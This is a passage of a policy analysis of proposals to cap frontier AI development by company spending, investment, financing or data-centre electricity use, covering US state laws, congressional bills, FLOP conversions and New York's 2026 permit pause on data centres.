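In the version that the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly concerns the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the text gives officials no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid fee. Over a year, the penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue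 of the smallest company covered. New York sets the same daily penalty, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

None of these laws forbids spending. No law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer that follows its published framework, reports incidents and passes its audits can invest as much as it wants.

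### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety rules should apply to large AI developers as companies. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They think training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models of this kind perform better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Legislators who rely on training compute must also decide whether to count the operations lost when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. A company's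 total spending already includes the cost of those operations.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Rules for the whole company could cover both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to finance, where products change quickly and US rules often depend on the size of the firm. Under their approach, developers could report regularly on any dangerous abilities they had found, without anyone having to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

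The $1 billion trigger would determine which companies are covered, but would not itself restrict them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those companies would have to do, and mention possibilities ranging from publishing information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. They don't propose a spending cap, but a legislature could attach one to the same definition.

Their test would also cover companies that a revenue test misses. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything, and it would then avoid the heavier duties in the three state laws. But neither test would cover a small group that produced something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They doubt that strict controls on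 possessing such models would work without close international coordination, and they worry about the effect on personal liberty.

### Powers to block or tax an investment

Suppose Microsoft wants to spend $30 billion of its own money on a data centre in Texas. Several laws can stop investments of that size, but none applies to this one.

The US Treasury's outbound-investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, is the nearest thing to a ban on investing in frontier AI. It forbids Americans to buy stakes in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or AI meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Americans must also report investments in Chinese developers of some less powerful systems. The rule does not limit what Americans spend on AI at home.

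Foreign-investment screening works in the opposite direction. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block one that threatens national security. If a foreign fund tried to buy a share of the company building the Texas site, the government might block the purchase, but the company could seek American investors instead.

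Competition authorities can stop one company from buying another. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Partnerships are harder to stop. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year considering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, then decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. In the Texas example, merger law would not apply because Microsoft would not be buying another company.

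A tax would discourage the project without forbidding it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, mainly to share the gains from AI. A tax on compute would instead fall on the chips or the work they do. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a 1 GW site, so a 10% tax on them would raise $2.6 billion. Spread over the life of the equipment, the tax would add about $0.6 billion, or 7%, to the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Doubling the yearly cost would require a tax of about 136%. A modest tax could therefore raise a lot of money, but it would be unlikely to stop a company that expected large profits or feared falling behind.

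Financial supervisors worry instead that the investments will fail. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper published by Vanderbilt University, treats over-investment in data centres and chips as a possible cause of an economic crisis. It puts the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI calculated in June that these companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would make them rely more on borrowing or savings. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system.

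Bank supervisors can limit how much a bank lends to one borrower, or make it hold more capital against risky loans. These powers protect the bank, but they don't stop a developer refused by one lender from trying another. Many AI loans now come from private-credit funds, which bank rules do not cover. If Microsoft had the cash for the Texas project, it would not need a loan.

Congress or the Texas legislature would therefore have to pass a new law to stop the project for being too large. Federal officials may already be affecting what such projects can earn. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. A company that could not sell access to its models would have less reason to build, but this practice does not limit how much it may spend.

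### What a dollar limit would allow

An older Epoch AI estimate put the cost of AI data centres at about $29 billion per gigawatt. In December 2026, Epoch AI's figure was $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with $44 billion in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Its December 2026 figure for total power was typically $30 billion per gigawatt.

The table applies the current figures to three possible limits. It converts dollars into chips using the ratio at the site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, where an estimated $9.0 billion of investment supports 199,000 H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that the whole site is used for one training run, with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

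| Investment | IT power | Total power | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.6 MW | 3.3 MW | 2,200 | 1.8 years |
| $1 billion | 26 MW | 33 MW | 22,000 | 66 days |
| $30 billion | 790 MW | 1 GW | 660,000 | 2.2 days |

A cap of $1 billion per site would forbid every data centre now making headlines, but it would still allow a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. It would restrict large runs less than it would restrict the experiments developers do between them and the number of customers they could serve. A cap of $30 billion would affect only a few of the largest projects, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expected in 2025 to cost more than $100 billion.

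The Omaha site suggests how quickly a dollar cap on investment would loosen as chips improved. Epoch AI projects that the site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, at a total cost of $15.0 billion. Each dollar invested there would then support 2.7 times as much compute as it does now.

Experts do not agree on what data centers cost today. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report, cites estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. Costs also differ between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that construction, excluding chips, costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. An international treaty that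 set the same spending limit in dollars for every country would therefore let Chinese companies build larger sites.

### Leases, partners and accounts

A company that cannot buy a cluster can rent one. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. At that rate, using the $1 billion cluster in the table for 66 days would cost about $40 million, plus the owner's profit. A developer could therefore use $1 billion worth of equipment while staying well within a $100 million limit on its own spending.

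The yearly figure also depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. It rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A company with a 1 GW site might therefore get under a limit of $10 billion a year by assuming a longer life for its chips.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes. For example, the widely quoted cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covered the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues propose seven accounting principles, partly to stop companies from gaming the numbers and partly to avoid discouraging safety work. If a limit included the cost of safety tests, a company close to the limit could comply by testing less.

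It can also be hard to tell who is investing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans, borrowed by other companies.

The largest part is for chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, can borrow up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the debt with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment. Broadcom, one of the suppliers, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

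The data centres have separate loans. Five projects in different places have borrowed a total of $15.2 billion, in amounts from $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion. Each will rent its building to a company called Fluidstack, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. A borrowing cap of $6 billion per project would have allowed all five, and a cap on Anthropic's own borrowing would not have covered the buildings or the chips.

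Legislators could instead count everything built for one developer's use, whoever owned it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators in other fields already treat companies under common control as one, and they expect evasion by a handful of well-known developers to be obvious. Their argument is persuasive for a company that splits itself into subsidiaries, but less so for Anthropic, Fluidstack and the builders, which are separate businesses with ordinary commercial reasons for their contracts. Companies often keep secret who rents which data centre, according to Epoch AI, so a law would have to make them disclose it.

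Joint ventures raise a similar problem. If three companies shared a project equally and the law counted only each one's share, a limit of $30 billion per company would allow a $90 billion site. If the law counted the full cost against every partner, it might bar a small company from taking a minor stake in a large public project. The state laws in force or about to take effect add an affiliate's revenue to a developer's only if one controls the other or both have the same controlling owner, so they do not count the revenue of a large investor without control.

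A government might restrict loan guarantees instead. Lenders charged AI XPV Platform 5.75% on $24 billion backed by Broadcom and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without that backing. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. That figure probably overstates the value of Broadcom's support, since the lenders who accepted the lower rate are also repaid first. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so it could have paid the extra interest, but it might not have been able to borrow as much without a guarantee.

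The effect of such rules would depend on whether money is already scarce. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI computing. Both could be right about different companies, because a famous developer backed by Google and Broadcom can borrow on terms that a new cloud company cannot get.

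### Would limits spread control or protect the leaders?

Supporters of limits fear that a few companies could use AI to gain decisive economic or political power. Ownership and spending figures partly support this concern. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84% more than the year before, according to Quartz (2026). An investment cap high enough to avoid affecting other companies would still restrict the ones that worry supporters most.

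A yearly limit on new chips could reduce the largest companies' relative lead, but critics are right that a complete halt would preserve it. Suppose one company has a million H100-equivalents and a rival has 200,000, a ratio of five to one. If a law let each add 100,000 a year, and the rival could afford to, after five years they would have 1.5 million and 700,000, a ratio of about two to one. If the law stopped all new building, the ratio would stay at five to one until the chips wore out.

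A freeze can also raise the value of what people already own. New York City limited the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 some were selling for more than $1 million. Owners of existing data centres could similarly charge higher rents if nobody could build new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would then pay more to the competitors they rent from.

Limits on borrowing could also strengthen the leaders. Google can pay for much of its computing from the profits of its other businesses, whereas Anthropic has relied on outside lenders, so making those loans harder to get would hurt Anthropic more. But even with the loans, separately owned companies may still depend on the same few suppliers. Under the present arrangements, Anthropic depends on Google, which designs the chips, supports the data-centre leases and sells a competing model.

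Critics also fear the fixed costs of regulation. A $5 million yearly audit would cost 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, 1% for one with $500 million, and about 0.01% for one with $47 billion, Anthropic's annualised revenue. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta argued New York's original bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training frontier models.

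Exemptions answer much of this objection. Under the three state laws, the company with $50 million in revenue would not need the full safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. If it trained a frontier model, it would still have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic information about the model. The revenue test will matter more as large training runs become common. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. LawAI, a legal research group, says regulation threatens innovation less where a few large companies have large, stable investments than where many start-ups are trying new uses.

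Exemptions have drawbacks, however. A company approaching $500 million in revenue might avoid growing past that threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Exemptions from a licence are also harder to justify than exemptions from a reporting duty. If a licence exists because large training runs are dangerous, a regulator cannot sensibly excuse a small company that wants to carry one out.

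Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, applied to firms of all sizes and offers some evidence of how broad rules affect concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites when regulators began to enforce the law in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for users in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. This supports the critics' warning about broad rules, but it is weaker evidence against laws that exempt small companies.

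Regulated companies may also influence the people who regulate them. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering an industry body that would make binding rules for all frontier developers, under a government supervisor. Companies could appeal to the supervisor and then to the courts. The largest developers would know more about the technology than almost anyone else involved, and could favour requirements that suited their own methods. But leaving AI unregulated can also help large companies. When a congressional committee proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, critics quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"* argued that the ban would benefit big technology companies.

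Some legislators want to give smaller groups public computing power. SB 1047 would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for research and innovation, but only once the legislature funded it. SB 53 later revived the idea. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), which is separate from SB 315, proposed an equivalent called ILCompute and went to a committee in February 2026. At the Omaha ratio, $1 billion of public money would buy 22,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of the compute at OpenAI's Abilene site. Many university researchers could use a cluster of that size, but it would not let them compete at the frontier unless leading developers also faced a strict cap.

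Antitrust law can stop leading AI companies from buying their rivals, but it rarely stops a company from growing by building. The United States has directly limited ownership in at least one industry. From 1994 until the start of 2003, the Federal Communications Commission capped how much radio spectrum a mobile-phone company could hold in any one area. After the cap ended, Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. The timing suggests that the cap helped keep large carriers separate, although regulators still had to approve both deals. Spectrum was much easier to cap than AI investment would be, because the government issued every licence and knew who held it.

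## What would a limit on electricity use catch?

Officials can measure electricity more easily than investment. Utilities meter their large customers, and most big data centres cannot open until a utility agrees to supply them. Four bills introduced in Congress in 2026 define the sites they cover by megawatts. One would halt construction and another would push data centres off the grid. The other two are about who pays for new power lines and power stations.

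### A halt with no end date

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", however little power it draws. It does not define "at scale". It also counts any site that can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if the site does no AI work.

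Once the bill became law, nobody could start building an AI data centre or continue work on one already under way. Owners could keep running existing sites but could not upgrade them. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so the ban might stop an owner from replacing old chips with faster ones. If courts read the ban more narrowly, existing sites could gain a lot of computing power without any new buildings.

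The moratorium has no end date. It would end only if Congress passed laws under which the federal government approved AI products before release, workers shared in the gains from AI, and government policies prevented job losses. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising household bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

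A later Congress could repeal the moratorium, so these conditions are more political commitments than legal barriers. They also don't fully address concerns about loss of control, because the federal review would come before release rather than before training.

The Secretary of Energy would publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter, covering its financing, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The report would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs, so readers would have to estimate computing from electricity use. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

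To stop construction from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, since even the EU's AI Act does not generally require official approval before a model's release.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same operative wording as the Senate bill. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9442, referred to two committees. In March, AP's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both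 bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first, but an analyst quoted in Edwards's *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026) expects a similar bill in the next Congress.

### Leaving the grid, or paying for it

In February 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, or GRID Act, in the U.S. Senate. It would require any private data centre that needs 20 MW or more to get all its energy, including its back-up supply, from sources separate from the grid, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Davidson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*, calls it the first bipartisan proposal to stop AI infrastructure from raising consumers' energy costs.

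Sites already in operation could stay on the grid for up to ten years if they were certified each year as not raising other customers' rates. An owner whose site did raise rates could still qualify by paying credits to offset the effect. The bill's text would also force these existing sites off the grid when the ten years ended, although Edwards describes it as a bar on new connections.

The GRID Act sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, so the minimum penalty would add about 4%. A 20 MW site would cost roughly $170 million a year at the same rate, and the minimum penalty would be more than twice that. Officials would therefore have to set penalties well above the minimum to deter the largest companies.

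The GRID Savings Act, which Senator Martin Heinrich introduced in August, would let large sites connect to the grid if they covered the costs. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, customers that need 150 MW or more at one connection point would pay in advance for the network upgrades they require. They would also provide financial security so that other customers don't bear the cost if a project fails. The committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026) compares the bill to the rules that new power plants have followed for two decades.

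The Ratepayer Protection Act has a similar aim but less force. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) sets out a standard for new contracts with data centres of 100 MW or more. Utilities would charge each data centre the full extra cost of the power stations and lines needed to serve it, even if it later closed. State regulators would have to start considering the standard within one year and decide within two, but they could reject it.

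The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 52 votes to 0, according to its *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that the full House then passed it by 417 to 3, but that on 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Senator Charles Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a law requiring data centres to cover their own costs.

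| Bill | Who is covered | Main rule | Does it restrict AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | AI use "at scale", or above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | No building or upgrading | Yes, by stopping expansion |
| GRID Act | Private data centres of 20 MW or more | No power from the grid | Indirectly, through delay and cost |
| GRID Savings Act | Any customer of 150 MW or more | Customer pays for grid upgrades | No |
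| Ratepayer Protection Act | New contracts with data centres of 100 MW or more | States consider making them pay | No |

Charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need would protect other customers, but would probably not slow AI much. A 1 GW site costs $38 billion to build. If it needed $1 billion of new lines and substations, paying for all of them would add less than 3% to that cost. If the owner also had to pay $3 billion for a new power station, the total increase would be about 11%.

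### Rules for connecting large customers

States regulate electricity sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Federal officials mostly want to connect data centres faster. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider taking charge of connections above 20 MW, the level at which the GRID Act would also begin to apply.

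On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to reform or justify their terms for connecting large users (Industrial Info Resources, *FERC to RTOs*). The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But one commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

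PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed something closer to a limit. Its plan would have let it cut supply to large customers that did not have matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the rules for cutting supply intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A federal megawatt limit that worked through grid operators could also be found to intrude on the states' authority unless Congress first gave FERC more power. The GRID Savings Act would give FERC authority over connections of 150 MW or more.

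*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five grid operators had filed new proposals by mid-November. PJM now proposes to study requests from large customers and new power stations together in a one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators focused on flexible use, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs. These proposals would affect how soon and on what terms a data centre could connect, but they would not cap AI's electricity use.

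Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority, and regulates large customers under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. The law generally applies to customers that want 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting one project several times. In an emergency, the grid operator can require large sites to reduce their demand or switch to back-up generators. These emergency measures would hardly restrict training, since a site that lost power for 40 hours a year would lose less than 0.5% of its computing time.

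### From megawatts to FLOP

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Counting the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, similarly estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis needed about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

A 20 MW site could therefore power about 14,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the site performs about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ per second. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 20 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, in about 200 days.

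Nvidia's newer B200 chip, which first shipped in late 2024, draws 1,000 watts and performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100. If overheads grow in proportion, each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, and 20 megawatts can power 10,000 of them. Training with 8-bit numbers could in theory double their speed, though EPRI doubts that developers will get the full benefit.

| Chips at a 20 MW site | Number of chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
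|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 14,000 | 20 days | 200 days | 5.5 years |
| B200, 16-bit | 10,000 | 13 days | 130 days | 3.5 years |
| B200, 8-bit | 10,000 | 6 days | 64 days | 21 months |

These times may be slightly too short. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips of this kind use only about 40% of the power in frontier data centres. At that share, an H100 would need 1.75 kilowatts and the 20-day run would take 25 days. The B200 figures can be checked against OpenAI's Abilene site, which has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), 824 MW of IT power. If cooling and other overheads add 20–40% to that, a 20 MW portion of a site like Abilene would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 to 16 days with 16-bit numbers, slightly longer than the 13 days in the table.

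A cap of 20 MW per site would therefore permit training runs that many lawmakers already consider large enough to need special rules. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computing that 14,000 H100s could complete in two days. But the cap would deter a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because few developers would wait years for a model that rivals might overtake in the meantime.

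### How far the frontier is above 20 MW

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 MW, so a 20 MW limit would have just caught it. By 2025, the largest training runs drew 100–150 MW. Yet DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American models, needed only about 3 MW. A rule based on power alone would have missed it, although the "at scale" test in the moratorium bill might have caught it.

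The largest sites clearly use dozens of times the power at which the moratorium bill and the GRID Act begin to apply, even allowing for errors in the estimates. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had the most, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI expects about one in five of these estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

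The whole Abilene site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. The moratorium would leave it running, along with the rest of the 15.7 GW of IT power that Epoch AI has identified worldwide. But the bill would prevent growth in the United States. New Carlisle could not expand to its planned 1,925 MW, and Microsoft could not finish Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

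EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest single training runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030. They start from the compute used in frontier training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year. Power grows more slowly because training runs have become longer and chips more efficient:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

With training compute growing fourfold a year, runs lengthening by 26% and efficiency rising by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and developers do not want to wait much longer for results. The forecast therefore assumes durations will grow by only 10–20% a year. Power would then grow faster, unless developers accept slower growth in compute.

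The upper end of the forecast is doubtful. Epoch AI says that it did not model in detail whether utilities could supply so much power. Unless developers spread it over several sites, even a 4 GW run would need a site with almost twice the planned capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin. But the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and reaching the lower end of the forecast would not require growth that fast.

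Legislators who wanted to affect only the frontier could choose a higher limit. Under a cap of 100 MW per site, B200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 days, or in about 17 days under a cap of 150 MW. Either cap would affect far fewer businesses than one of 20 MW, but would do less to slow large training runs.

### Ordinary cloud sites

The 20 MW test in the moratorium bill does not depend on what a site's computers are doing. This makes it easier to enforce than a test based on use, because inspectors can find power capacity, rack supply and cooling pipes on a building's plans, while an owner can switch servers from AI to other work in minutes.

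But many other sites have the same features. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a rack with two of them reaches the bill's 20-kilowatt limit. A rack packed with ordinary processors can reach it too. Read literally, the bill requires only one such rack, so a 25 MW site for online shopping or bank payments could count as an AI data centre because of that one rack. A weather service's liquid-cooled supercomputer could count too, and the moratorium bill has no exception for scientific or government sites. The GRID Act exempts data centres that major federal agencies own or run, or that contractors run for them.

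The other bills do not single out AI. The GRID Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act would cover any data centre above their thresholds, and the GRID Savings Act would also cover a large aluminium smelter. That is reasonable for bills about the cost of the grid, since a new power line costs the same whatever the electricity is for.

The bills also differ in how easily an owner could divide a project to stay below the limit. The moratorium bill counts connected sites under common control together, and the Ratepayer Protection Act does the same for facilities on the same campus. The GRID Act has no such rule, so an owner might argue that five neighbouring buildings of 19 MW each were five separate data centres. The GRID Savings Act measures demand at a single connection point, which might encourage the owner of a 200 MW project to ask for two connections.

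### A fixed limit gets looser

A fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing as chips become more efficient. EPRI cites a study of 47 chips that found computing per watt improved 26% a year, and data on nine widely used AI chips that suggest 40%. The larger study is statistically stronger, but the smaller set may better represent the chips that frontier developers buy.

If computing per watt improves by 26% a year, a 20 MW site could do about three times as much computing after five years. At 40% a year, it could do more than five times as much. The 200-day run on H100s would then take 64 days at the slower rate and 38 at the faster one. Better algorithms would make the limit even less restrictive.

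A government could keep the limit on compute constant by lowering the limit on megawatts as chips become more efficient. If computing per watt rose 40% a year, a 20 MW limit would have to fall to 3.7 MW after five years. The lower limit would affect many more ordinary businesses, whose need for power might not have changed. A limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents would avoid this problem, but officials would then have to inspect the chips instead of reading a meter.

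### Data centres with their own power

A utility can enforce a limit only on the electricity it supplies. When the Colossus site in Memphis doubled to 200,000 chips in 2025, its owner used gas generators while waiting for a larger grid connection. A cap on grid power would have missed their output. The moratorium bill avoids this gap because it uses a site's rated capacity or total peak load, wherever the power comes from. But officials could not rely on the utility's meter to check compliance, and would need inspections or records of fuel purchases.

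The GRID Act would make this problem much more common, because every new private data centre above 20 MW would have to find its own electricity supply. A regulator could no longer restrict these sites by refusing them a grid connection. The bill would partly make up for the lost information by requiring owners to publish their use of gas, water and other utilities.

Generating power on site might cost more, but electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre. Getting turbines and permits could be a bigger obstacle. The GRID Act requires on-site power plants to comply with environmental laws based on their actual use and emissions, so the officials who issue air-pollution permits could have more influence over new data centres than utilities.

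## What has happened where data-centre building was paused?

### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide data-centre moratorium in the United States. Under the order, the Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold applications for certain permits to build or expand data centres of 50 MW or more. The pause ends when the state finishes studying how such sites affect energy, water, air quality and noise, or after one year, whichever comes first.

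DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes several exceptions to the pause. An application can proceed if the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) had judged it complete before the order. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits. Sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, and so is Empire AI, the state's own AI research consortium. A company could also avoid the order by building a site of 49 MW. But the pause still applies to a site already under construction if it needs one of the paused permits.

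It is unclear how much building the order has stopped. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a figure of $10 billion in its headline. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 260 MW of fully equipped data centres, or about 830 MW of buildings without servers and network equipment. Either is a small part of the nearly 12 GW of requests waiting for a grid connection in May, though developers often file requests for projects they never build. New York had relatively little building to stop. It had not attracted the biggest sites, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), and none of the country's five largest is there.

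The study has started slowly. The state's Public Service Commission published a draft plan on 17 September. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a staff report by Fingerlakes1.com, the study will cover water supplies, air quality, noise and public health as well as the effect on electricity customers. But Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and other organisations complain in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) that the plan concentrates on how data centres connect to the grid and gives too little attention to the harms Hochul cited when she signed the order.

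The commission first gave the public 30 days to comment, then added two weeks. Fifty-six legislators asked for a longer period and for hearings around the state (New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026)). In mid-November, four months into a pause of at most twelve, the two sides were still arguing about what to study. Earthjustice wanted a second technical conference because speakers at the first had assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centres until 2035 or later (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)).

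### The bill Hochul has not signed

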